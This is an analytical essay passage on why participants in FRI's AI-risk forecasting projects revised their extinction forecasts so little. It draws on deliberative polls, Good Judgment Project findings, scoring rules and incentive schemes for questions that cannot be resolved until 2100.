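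Manchester and the AI collaboration did differ in how many people changed sides. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should look beyond whether a group became more or less polarized and also ask whether deliberation changed who agrees with whom or moved everyone in parallel. In Manchester, about 10% to 15% of people changed sides on a typical question. In the AI collaboration nobody did, and the two groups' forecasts never overlapped.

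FRI's selection partly explains this. A random sample includes people of every view, many of them near the middle, where a small shift can change which side they are on. FRI took its two groups from opposite ends of the range, so almost nobody was close enough to the middle to change sides. If a deliberative poll invited only people who had answered 0 or 10, few of them would change sides either. In Dallas, Republicans who began at 0 on the Trans-Pacific Partnership ended at an average of 5.05, but that was one of the two biggest changes among people with the strongest views. On the Green New Deal, Republicans who began at 0 ended at 0.89.

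Deliberative polls also give people more motivation, as well as more time. Fishkin and colleagues argue that people usually ignore politics because one opinion among millions makes no difference, but that a weekend in a group of 13 makes each person feel their view counts. Citing the psychologist Kunda, they say people try harder to be accurate when they expect to justify their judgments to others or think the judgments will affect someone. If that is why deliberative polls work, their results partly support the idea that AI risk debates change few minds because too little is at stake. The XPT's participants also had to justify their forecasts, but few are likely to have thought that a forecast for 2100 would affect anyone.

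None of these studies varied how long people deliberated. Farrar and colleagues conjecture that more sustained discussion would have more effect than a single weekend, and that people entrenched far from their fully informed view might need far longer. Organisers could test this by randomly assigning some groups to one weekend and others to four.

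## Do forecasters who work harder change their forecasts more?

Forecasting tournaments record who changed their forecasts, how often, and whether the new forecasts were more accurate. If the event is due soon, researchers can check accuracy by waiting to see what happens. Deliberative polls don't allow this check, because nobody can show that a Dallas voter who became more favorable to the Trans-Pacific Partnership was right to do so.

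Most of that record comes from the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues found the first superforecasters. The project beat four other university-based groups in a competition to forecast world events, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015.

### How the project worked

Forecasters chose among 100 to 150 questions in each of four seasons of about nine months, such as whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through 31 January 2012. The 199 questions in the first two seasons stayed open for an average of 109 days (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015, *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*). Forecasts in the project ran from 1 to 549 days ahead (*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks*, 2026).

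The project used the Brier score, a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily. If a forecaster gave probability *p* to the answer that turned out to be correct on a yes-or-no question, the score was:

2 × (1 − *p*)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who gave a 75% chance to what happened scores 0.125, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Each forecast stood until the forecaster replaced it, and the project averaged the scores over the days, so people had a reason to revise out-of-date forecasts. Because forecasters picked their own questions, the researchers compared each score with other people's scores on the same question.

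Participants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. Those who forecast at least 25 questions in a season received $150 or $250, regardless of their accuracy. Leaderboards listed the best performers.

*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes experiments that the organisers also built into the tournament. In the first season, they randomly assigned some people to about 45 minutes of training and others to none. They also randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join a team that argued and shared news on a website.

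### Time, practice and teamwork

In their 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues looked at 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons and made at least 30 forecasts. These are the correlations with accuracy, with the signs turned round so that a positive number means better forecasts:

| | Who decided it? | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made per question | The forecaster | 0.49 |
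| Time spent viewing a question before forecasting | The forecaster | 0.30 |
| Number of questions attempted | The forecaster | −0.07 (could be chance) |
| Working in a team | Random assignment | 0.30 |
| Training in probability | Random assignment | 0.17 |

People who returned to a question more often were clearly more accurate. But nobody assigned them to return, so the causation could run in several directions. Mellers and colleagues suggest that cleverer and better-informed people may have enjoyed the task more and so kept at it. Part of the link also arises because people who return can use newer information. In the first season, untrained people working alone had average error scores of 0.44 on forecasts made in a question's first week and 0.31 on those made in its last week, because more was known by then. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the advantage of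 frequent updaters disappeared.

The results on teams are more reliable because people were randomly assigned to them. Team members were more accurate and spent longer on each question, but they revised only slightly more often. In the second season, people working alone made an average of 1.4 forecasts per question and people in teams made 1.6. The teams' advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for how often and how late people forecast. Discussion seems to have improved people's forecasts more than it increased how often they revised them.

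People who saw others' forecasts but not the reasons for them did a little better than people working alone, though they revised no more often. Teams did better still, so discussion helped further.

Training that took no more than an hour also improved forecasters' scores. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training experiment through all four seasons. The lessons covered how to start from the historical frequency of similar events, how to average several estimates, and which common biases to look out for. People who had the probability training scored 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained people in successive seasons.

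That improvement did not come from longer hours. In the final season, trained forecasters reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and writing, and untrained forecasters reported 4.1, which is not a significant difference. Previous experience made no significant difference to accuracy either, although forecasters chose whether to return each season. Trained forecasters did make more forecasts per question every year, but the gap was often small enough to be chance. Chang and colleagues write that this extra practice helped to explain the benefit of training in three of the four seasons, but their results support this only for the first and third.

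A Good Judgment Project forecaster who worked four hours a week for nine months spent roughly 150 hours, nearly twice what the median skeptic spent on FRI's 2023 project. But those hours were spread over some 50 or 60 questions, or about three hours each, which is close to what the Dallas voters spent on each subject. The Good Judgment Project therefore provides no evidence about what happens to a forecast after 80 hours of work on one question.

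Hours are also becoming a poorer measure of effort. De Neufville, who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do a week of his research and analysis in half an hour. He also reports that top human forecasters already use AI. In an experiment with 991 people, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues found that AI assistants made human forecasters more accurate (*AI-augmented predictions*, 2025). Forecasters might get far more done in eighty hours today than they did in 2023.

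### Frequent updates and small ones

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 forecasters, who worked alone and had each revised their forecasts on at least ten questions, made those revisions. To keep luck from producing a false pattern, the researchers measured each person's revision habits on a random half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half.

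The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, one to begin with and one update, and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. Atanasov and colleagues divided people at the median into frequent and infrequent updaters, and into those who took large and small steps:

| Style of updating | People | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.374 |
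| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.432 |

The labels "frequent" and "small" are relative. "Frequent" means more than 1.6 forecasts on a question that typically stayed open for about three months, and a "small" step could be as large as 19 points.

Updating often and updating in small steps seem to reflect different strengths. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than others but ended up more accurate. They logged in more often, clicked on more links to news stories and knew more about politics. People who updated in small steps did not read more news, but their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. People who often re-entered the same number were slightly less accurate, despite the extra work.

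These findings are correlational, but Atanasov and colleagues also had the training experiment. Trained people made updates 12% smaller than untrained people did, averaging 19 points instead of 22. They also updated 15% more often, though that difference could be due to chance. Since the organisers assigned the training at random, it probably caused the smaller updates. The paper's claim that smaller updates made people more accurate is less secure, because the organisers didn't assign update sizes.

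More recently, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found the same association in a larger group. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, they analysed 990 sets of individual forecasters' results from the project's last three seasons. Forecasters who updated in smaller steps tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.57), as did those who made more forecasts per question (0.52). Accuracy in the previous season had a stronger correlation with accuracy than either, at 0.70. The accuracy measure gives extra credit for answering more questions, so it somewhat favours active forecasters.

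### Ten small moves or one large one

Suppose Ana and Ben each start at 20% on a question that stays open for 110 days, and each ends at 30%. Ana raises her forecast by one point every ten days, making ten updates in all. Ben stays at 20% for 100 days and then makes a single ten-point update. A survey at the start and the end would record the same ten-point change for both.

Their Brier scores, averaged over the 110 days, depend on when Ben moves and on what happens:

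| | The event happens | It doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, ten one-point moves | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| Ben, one ten-point move after 100 days | 1.25 | 0.09 |
| Ben, the same move after 10 days | 1.01 | 0.17 |

If the event happens, Ana does better than Ben would have by moving late, but worse than he would have by moving early. Which pattern is better depends on when the evidence arrived. If evidence that the event was likelier became public on the tenth day, Ben should have jumped then and Ana was too slow. If it came in gradually, Ana tracked it and Ben wasn't paying attention.

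Atanasov and colleagues recalculated people's final forecasts as if every update had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the updates worsened scores by up to 4%, while making them 20% to 30% larger improved scores by about 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones. So telling people to make small updates would not make them more accurate, and most were already slightly too cautious. For FRI's median skeptic, who started at 0.1%, even a one-percentage-point update would have been very large.

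### News and persuasion

The forecasters Atanasov and colleagues studied could not see anyone else's forecasts, so no opponent persuaded them to change their own. The main changes were in the news and in the time left before each question closed. A question about whether a president will leave office by June is regularly affected by new polls, protests and resignations, and each is a reason to revise.

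Forecasters can have reason to change a forecast even when nothing happens. One question in the first season asked whether government forces would be involved in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The project's best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the historical rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as time passed. If an event is equally likely on any day, a 20% chance over four months should fall to about 11% after two months without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. The trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

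By the same arithmetic, the passage of time gives someone forecasting AI risk almost no reason to revise. Eight weeks are half of a four-month question, but only about 0.2% of the time between April 2023 and the end of 2100. On the same assumption, a 20% forecast for 2100 should fall to about 19.96% after eight uneventful weeks. Someone who thinks the danger lies decades ahead should not lower their forecast at all. FRI's project therefore lacked much of what makes good geopolitical forecasters revise so often, however good the debate was. Its forecasters did have news to react to, since GPT-4 had just come out.

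Skeptics and concerned participants in the AI risk debates had seen much of the same evidence, and each side wanted the other to weigh it differently. The Good Judgment Project offers little evidence on that kind of change. It assigned people to teams at random, gave each team a shared score, and encouraged constructive criticism, so its teams were not opposing camps. Karvetski and colleagues used a language model to look for 60 features of reasoning in 55,463 written explanations from the project, and fewer than 1% of the explanations expressed disagreement with a teammate. This understates how often people disagreed, because it covers only each person's first explanation on a question and includes people who worked alone.

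The project came closer to testing persuasion in its last season, when forecasters read other people's explanations without seeing the probabilities attached, rated how useful they were, and could then revise their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues did not analyse those revisions, but they found that an explanation's rating had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast it supported and 0.62 with a measure of the explanation's length. Long explanations were no more accurate than short ones. In a separate, later set of forecasts, readers' ratings picked out accurate forecasts about as well as the language model did. If readers are this easily impressed by length, an explanation that persuades them may not make their forecasts more accurate. FRI paid some of the XPT's prize money for persuasive explanations.

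The Good Judgment Project weakens the explanation that the skeptics stayed put because they don't change their minds. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters. As a group, superforecasters in the project made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time, while ordinary forecasters working alone made two and moved by 20. People's updating habits were also very stable. Atanasov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between how often people updated on one half of the questions and how often they did on the other. So the skeptics probably came from a group that was unusually willing to update, though on questions where events kept giving them reasons to. They more likely stayed put on AI because of the question, or what they thought of the arguments, than because of a general reluctance to revise.

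### Tournaments and deliberative polls

The Good Judgment Project and the deliberative polls both found people who changed their views after reading and talking. FRI's 2023 project shared some features with each:

| | Deliberative poll | Good Judgment Project | FRI's AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A random sample of the public, or those of them who accept | Graduates who volunteer and choose their questions | People chosen for their opposing views |
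| Feedback on their answers | None | A score whenever a question closes | None on the main question |
| What counts as change | A shift in average support between two surveys | Each new probability | A shift in probability between start and end |
| Is the change an improvement? | Organisers can show only that people know more | The outcome settles it | Unknown until events settle it |

Participants in different studies differ in how attached they are to their first answer. Many members of the public have no firm view of a subject before a deliberative poll. Good Judgment forecasters often had views, but few had much at stake in them. Atanasov and colleagues point out that a mostly American group would feel less strongly about a change of leader in Zimbabwe than about central questions in American politics. FRI, by contrast, chose participants because they had a position, and some of the concerned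 group worked on AI safety for a living.

Feedback let the Good Judgment forecasters learn that they had been overconfident. Mellers and colleagues found that early forecasts made with 100% certainty were right only about 70% of the time. A few such lessons could make anyone more willing to revise their first forecast. People in a deliberative poll can learn that they had a fact wrong, but not that their final opinion was wrong. On the main question, about 2100, FRI's participants could learn from each other and from the news, but they got no score.

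FRI's headline figures measure how far participants' final forecasts were from their first ones, not how often they reconsidered, so it is easy to exaggerate how stubborn the participants were. Someone who moved up five times and down five times, ending where they began, would show no change in these figures, while tournament researchers would count all ten revisions. Deliberative polls also miss such revisions.

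Changing a forecast does not always improve it, even when events can show who was right. Forecasters who made large, infrequent updates had the worst scores, while people who changed little often did so because they had been nearly right from the start. We would therefore expect small changes both from good forecasters and from people who have stopped considering new evidence. In the Good Judgment Project, researchers could tell the two apart within months by their scores. They can't do this for a skeptic who went from 0.10% to 0.12% on AI risk, because events have not yet settled the question.

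## What did participants stand to gain from a forecast about 2100?

Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project usually learned within months how well they had done. FRI could score XPT participants on questions that resolved by 2030, but for questions about 2100 it had to reward something else. That choice affects how to interpret the tournament's best-known numbers.

### What FRI paid for

The organisers recruited partly through Astral Codex Ten, offering $2,000 to $10,000 to people who could spend about three hours a week on the tournament. They expected it to last 12 to 16 weeks and said pay would depend on engagement and accuracy. At three hours a week, even the lowest payment comes to between $42 and $56 an hour.

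Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI held back part of its grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-run forecasts. It used a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. Karger saw little use in such bonuses for 2100, because it is hard to make anyone care about winning $10 that far in the future. For each long-run risk, FRI instead asked participants what they believed and what they thought superforecasters and experts in the field would each say. It paid participants for the accuracy of those two guesses and nothing for their own beliefs.

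FRI's report mostly uses estimates that participants were not paid to get right, including the median AI expert's 3% chance of extinction from AI and the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

Some participants may have misunderstood the scoring. McCluskey recalls that FRI scored long-run forecasts by how closely they matched the median of people he had not interacted with. He may have confused the paid guesses with the unpaid beliefs. If he thought this at the time, others may have too, and some of the "beliefs" may have shifted towards what participants expected others to say.

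FRI also gave cash prizes for persuasion, based on teammates' votes for the most useful comments and explanations. It wanted to reward explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, but nobody could check that for forecasts about 2100, so in practice the prizes went to comments that teammates liked. McCluskey didn't pay much attention to the prizes.

FRI paid participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration by the hour. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no payment for accuracy in their methods, either on the main question or on the cruxes due to resolve by 2030. If there was none, a skeptic who finished at 0.1% and one who finished at 10% would have earned the same for the same hours. The study therefore addressed much of the complaint about time but left the stakes as low as before. The small movement in forecasts is evidence against too little engagement as the explanation,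 but almost no evidence against too little at stake.

### What a wrong answer would cost

Suppose FRI had tried to pay for accuracy anyway, with up to $1,000 for the best possible forecast of extinction from AI by 2100. Assume for now that somebody will be there to pay and somebody to collect. Under a quadratic rule, which is the Brier score turned into money, a person who reports a probability *r* receives:

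- $1,000 × (1 − (1 − *r*)²) if the event happens
- $1,000 × (1 − *r*²) if it doesn't

If that person really believes the probability is *p*, the expected cost of reporting *r* instead works out at:

$1,000 × (*p* − *r*)²

Someone who believes 1% and reports 0.1% gives up $1,000 × 0.009², or about 8 cents. Reporting zero would cost them 10 cents.

A logarithmic rule is much harsher on people who call something nearly impossible and turn out to be wrong. It pays $1,000 times the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, plus a fixed sum so that they don't start in debt. The expected cost of reporting *r* is then:

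$1,000 × [*p* × ln(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))]

For the same person, this comes to about $14. They think extinction has a 1% chance, and they would be $2,303 worse off if it happened and $9 better off if it didn't.

These are the costs for some of the gaps that came up in FRI's projects. The last column discounts the logarithmic cost at 3% a year over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, which divides it by about ten:

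| Believes | Reports | Cost, quadratic | Cost, logarithmic | Logarithmic, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | $0.08 | $14 | $1.40 |
| 0.1% | 0.0000001% | $0.001 | $13 | $1.28 |
| 20% | 25% | $2.50 | $7 | $0.70 |
| 20% | 0.1% | $40 | $882 | $88 |

Under the quadratic rule, the skeptic who started at 0.0000001% could have been a million times too low and lost only a tenth of a cent. In FRI's survey of the public, people asked in the ordinary way gave AI a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When FRI showed the same people a list of rare events with their probabilities, their median estimate fell to one in 30 million. The difference between those two answers is worth 40 cents under the same rule.

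The reward for doing more research is smaller still. A skeptic at 0.1% who thinks a week's reading has a 10% chance of raising their forecast to 1% and a 90% chance of lowering it to zero should expect the reading to increase their payment by just under a cent. To make the gap between 0.1% and 1% worth $100, the organisers would have to offer about $1.2 million under the quadratic rule, or ten times that if they paid in 2100.

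The long wait until 2100 is only part of the problem. Even if the question resolved tomorrow, the quadratic rule would pay only 8 cents for the difference between 0.1% and 1%, because both numbers are close to zero. The logarithmic rule does better, but it creates debts that nobody could collect, such as the more than $20,000 that the skeptic at 0.0000001% would owe if the event happened.

Participants had only a few cents at stake on the answer, so their other motives mattered more. The organisers' call for participants appealed to people who wanted to help society understand these risks, and many probably did want to get the answer right. People who care about the subject may also care about what governments do with the forecasts. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that advisers with political beliefs may shade their advice to influence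 a decision, and that the usual payment schemes are not designed for this. There is no evidence that anyone in the XPT did so, but the payment was too small to prevent it.

### Nobody collects after an extinction

All of this assumed that the forecaster could be paid whatever the outcome. Lehmann gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy when the quarter is over. If the firm goes bankrupt, it can't pay, so the employee does best by answering zero, whatever the real risk.

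For extinction the sum is easy. If the event happens, the payment is worthless. Only the other case counts, and there the expected payment under the quadratic rule is:

(1 − *p*) × $1,000 × (1 − *r*²)

The expected payment is highest when *r* is zero, for every value of *p* below 100%. Even someone who thought extinction 99% likely would earn the most by reporting zero. Honesty would also cost concerned participants far more than skeptics. A skeptic who truthfully reported 0.1% would lose a tenth of a cent compared with reporting zero, while a concerned participant who truthfully reported 25% would lose about $47.

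Waiting until 2100 gives a forecaster less to gain from honesty but no reason to lie. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty if the organisers score each forecast only with some fixed probability, since this shrinks every expected payment by the same factor. Discounting a delayed payment has the same effect. Extinction wipes out the payment in only one outcome, so it changes which forecast has the highest expected payment.

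### Paying people to predict each other

FRI's alternative was reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe it as a way to get careful answers to questions that nobody can resolve in time. It works like this:

1. The organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and split them into two groups that can't see each other's work.
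2. They ask everyone the same question and tell them that the target is the other group's median forecast.
3. Once everyone has answered, they work out the two medians.
4. They pay each person according to the squared distance between that person's forecast and the other group's median. If the other group's median is 2%, someone who said 1.5% earns more than someone who said 0.1%.

This can all happen within days, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone survives until 2100. In theory, people will report what they believe instead of what they think others will say, because each forecaster expects the other group to consist of careful people trying to work out the truth. The best guess about what such people will conclude is the conclusion the forecaster's own careful work leads to.

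Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can put in no effort and say zero, do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same number, so whichever answer they all choose, none of them gains by switching alone. But if Anna always builds the serious model, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, they can win only by building it too.

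The argument also assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that everyone who does the serious work expects others who do it to reach the same answer. This assumption fails for the AI question. In 2023, two groups spent weeks on the subject and finished with estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Charlie could build a careful model of AI risk and still have no idea which number Anna's would produce.

The paper also gives a formal model, in which forecasters care somewhat about the truth and somewhat about the prize. If *T* is a forecaster's best guess about the truth, *M* is the average forecast they expect from the others, *α* is how much they care about the truth and *π* is the size of the prize, then the best report is:

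(*α* × *T* + *π* × *M*) / (*α* + *π*)

In the model, *T* and *M* are the same because everyone receives unbiased information and has no reason to expect others to see things differently. But when people expect others to disagree with them, a bigger prize makes their reports less honest. A superforecaster who believes 0.1% but expects the other group to say 2% should report 1.05% if the truth and the prize matter equally to them, and about 1.5% if the prize matters three times as much.

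FRI avoided this in the XPT by asking for beliefs and guesses separately. Karger also told Rodriguez and Harris that the method depends on whom people have to predict. Someone asked to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complicated subject would do well to answer 50%.

Karger and colleagues discuss four other ways in which the scheme could go wrong. Forecasters might copy a bias they expect in the other group. They might be lazy, or agree on an answer with a friend in the other group. Or they might leave out something they know because the other group doesn't know it. For this last problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a given fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an article in an obscure language, but it would not help with information that people deliberately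 withhold, such as the biology expert's reasons for worrying about synthetic biology or Ume's ideas about how to reach superintelligence.

### Evidence that it works

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, a little over three weeks ahead, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly told some that the five most accurate forecasters, judged by Brier score, would win $100 each. They told others that the prizes would go to the five whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. They told a control group that five people would win $100 each by lottery.

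| Group | People | Median error (lower is better) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery only | 433 | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| Brier score | 423 | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| Superforecasters, Brier score | 17 | −0.87 | 135 minutes |

(The researchers standardised the errors so that the lottery group's average is zero.)

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against the truth, and both did better than the lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse than the Brier score but still better than the lottery. The effect is surprising because five $100 prizes among 428 people average only $1.17 each. People may respond to being judged on accuracy even when they have little money to gain, so the sums in cents above probably understate the effect of a token reward.

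The test was very different from the XPT's problem, though. Lehmann points out that participants predicted the forecasts of a separate expert panel of superforecasters, whereas the method proposes that participants predict each other. They may well have assumed that the superforecasters knew better, in which case predicting the panel and predicting the truth are nearly the same task. The XPT's experts and superforecasters did not trust each other's AI forecasts in this way. The 2021 questions also concerned topics with plenty of public data. Someone who looks up the oil price has a good idea of what a superforecaster will predict for three weeks later, but there is no similar data on extinction.

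Prizes for the top few forecasters can also distort forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) warns that winner-take-all contests can encourage people to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, someone who reports zero will beat an honest forecaster 99 times in 100.

Karger and colleagues then used the method on a question that nobody could resolve. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated American deaths from COVID-19 under 11 different policies and two combinations of them, and each team predicted the other's estimates. The teams converged, and Karger and colleagues think the resulting ranking of the policies looks sensible in hindsight. But agreement is hard to interpret when people earn money by agreeing. If FRI had paid the XPT's two camps to match each other's medians and the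 gap had closed, we could not have told whether anyone had been persuaded.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence is too weak to recommend using any of them yet. In the most relevant study in the review, on low-probability events, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that scoring people against a combination of everyone's estimates made them about as accurate as the Brier score did, and more accurate than no reward. In another study, on Australian box office takings, people rewarded for being close to the median did better than random guessing but much worse than they did on other questions scored against the real takings, though those questions may have been easier.

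### Groupthink and two alternatives

McCluskey could not tell whether FRI's scheme helped or hurt. He thought it might discourage forecasters from using evidence that is hard to put into words or check, since the people they were trying to match would not have it. He also thought it rewarded groupthink. Karger and colleagues trace the idea behind the scheme to John Maynard Keynes, who imagined a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers will pick, rather than their own favourites.

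The objection is a good one, but it doesn't explain why the camps stayed apart. A reward for matching other people's forecasts should pull everyone towards the middle. If it affected people's stated beliefs at all, the true gap between experts and superforecasters was probably wider than FRI recorded, unless participants tried to match only their own side. McCluskey also suspected that the incentives were too weak to matter much, leaving people free to pursue either the truth or their ideology.

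The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed another scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, in 2004. It asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how many others will give each answer, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. Suppose the question is whether the risk of extinction from AI is above 1%. If 40% of people say yes, but the typical prediction was 25%, everyone who said yes scores ln(40/25), or 0.47, and everyone who said no scores ln(60/75), or −0.22. A second score rewards people for predicting the split accurately.

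This scheme rewards honesty because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than people who don't. Someone who privately thinks the risk is above 1% will therefore expect the average prediction to underestimate how common that answer is. The strongest believers in AI risk in the XPT overestimated other people's forecasts, as this would suggest. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. But few people can understand how the method works, and Lehmann thinks a reward can't motivate people who don't understand it.

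Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a method closer to a market. Forecasters take turns, and each sees every earlier forecast before making their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecaster has seen the most, so the organisers treat that person's forecast as a stand-in for the truth. They pay the last few forecasters a flat fee and everyone else for how much they improved on the previous forecast, judged against that final forecast.

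At $1,000 per unit under a logarithmic rule, someone who moves the forecast from 1% to 5% would gain about $124 if the last forecaster says 10% and lose about $25 if the last forecaster says 1%. These sums are far larger than the few cents from the quadratic rule, and the organisers can settle them straight away.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is a stable strategy if, among other things, forecasters are rational and start from the same prior probabilities, so that they differ only in the evidence they have seen. But the paper explains that such forecasters must eventually agree if they keep sharing their forecasts. The XPT's participants did not agree, so they probably either were not all rational or started from different priors. In a market on AI risk, a forecaster's earnings could depend largely on which camp the last forecaster came from.

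All these schemes are meant to make people work hard and report honestly. They offer less to someone who has thought about AI risk, sincerely puts it at 0.1% and says so.

### Near and distant questions in the XPT

Karger and colleagues noted in a 2025 article that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the distant future, where feedback that could embarrass them is far off.

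The payments fit the article's explanation from stakes, but the pattern of convergence, taken at face value, is the opposite of what that explanation predicts. Participants' payments depended on their own forecasts up to 2030, but not on their beliefs about 2100. If that made the difference, the two sides should have moved closer on the near-term questions, yet Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was very little convergence on the short-run indicators. The groups did converge somewhat on extinction from AI by 2050 and 2100 and on extinction from all causes, the questions on which FRI paid nothing for people's own beliefs.

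This result can't be taken at face value, because Karger acknowledged that too few people forecast any one short-run question twice. One question may also be an exception. McCluskey noticed that forecasts of the cost of the largest AI training run converged more than forecasts on most other AI questions, and the domain experts' forecast fell from $10 billion to $180 million. That looks like the movement the explanation predicts. But only two domain experts answered the companion question about the computing power used in the largest AI experiment. If about as few answered the cost question, one person changing their mind or dropping out could have produced the whole shift.

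The gaps between the groups' forecasts are easier to compare. Rosenberg and colleagues write that experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term AI developments, and give the example of when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The experts said 2030 and the superforecasters 2035. Those dates sound close, but the groups look further apart when one compares probabilities. The first two rows below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

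| Event | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad as early as 2025 (it did) | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 9% | 1% | 9 |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

On the Bostrom question, which resolves within eight years of the tournament, the groups were about as far apart in relative terms as they were on extinction. In percentage points, they were further apart on both near-term questions than on extinction. This suggests that a nearer deadline and a promised bonus were not enough to bring the groups together. It doesn't contradict the 2025 article, which is about the strongest believers in AI risk, not experts in general.

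Participants may also have had less to lose on the near-term questions than the explanation assumes. In the Good Judgment Project, the fee did not depend on accuracy, so any stakes probably came from the leaderboards. In the XPT, an expert who was badly wrong about the Olympiad lost part of a bonus, but the institute's account of the 38 resolved questions compares groups of forecasters and names no individuals.

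McCluskey thought of one way a forecast about the distant future could benefit him personally. If FRI rescored the tournament in 2050 and he came in the top tenth, he would be one of perhaps a dozen people with a proven record of forecasting 28 years ahead. He could imagine someone finding that valuable enough to revive him from cryonic suspension. The idea occurred to him only towards the end of the tournament.

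## Do larger stakes make people revise their beliefs?

Under a common scoring rule, even a $1,000 prize for accuracy about 2100 would have been worth only eight cents to someone choosing between forecasts of 0.1% and 1%. Such low stakes explain the small changes in forecasts only if people with more to gain would have changed theirs more. Researchers can't yet score forecasts about 2100, but they have often varied the reward for accuracy on questions whose answers were already known.

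People with more at stake might think harder and reach a different answer, or they might admit to an answer they had already held privately. Either would narrow the gap between two camps in a tournament, but only the first is a change of mind.

### What payment does to effort and judgment

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments in which people earned nothing, a little or a lot for performing well. The most common result was no change in average performance, but payment often made answers less scattered, probably because fewer people answered carelessly.

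Payment helped most when a task needed only attention. In one experiment, people heard eight pairs of digits and nouns, such as "3" and "frogs", and then had to name the noun paired with a digit. They got 55% right when five cents were at stake and 18% when one cent was. Their pupils also widened slightly more for the larger sum, a sign of mental effort. Payment made little difference when a task was so hard that more effort didn't help.

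Payment sometimes made people less accurate. In a 1986 experiment, people saw students' grades and predicted which students had won honors. They had a simple formula that was right 70% of the time, and the researchers warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid people mostly followed it and got 66% right. People paid ten cents per correct answer tended to abandon it for their own judgment and got 63%. The difference is small, but the AI skeptics faced a similar choice. They started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which works like a formula, and a large prize might have led them to look harder for exceptions. Looking harder made predictions worse in the honors experiment, but nobody has a tested formula for human extinction, so it could as easily make those forecasts better.

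In these studies, paying people something instead of nothing changed their behavior more often than raising a modest payment did. This fits the 2021 forecasting experiment by Karger and colleagues, in which prizes averaging just over a dollar per person improved accuracy. FRI paid nothing for people's own beliefs about 2100, so it may have missed an effect that even small payments could have produced.

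Camerer and Hogarth doubt that incentives do much unless people also get feedback on their earlier decisions, which no forecaster will get on a question about 2100. This is a conjecture, and the 2021 experiment is some evidence against it, because participants made their forecasts before they could see how any had turned out.

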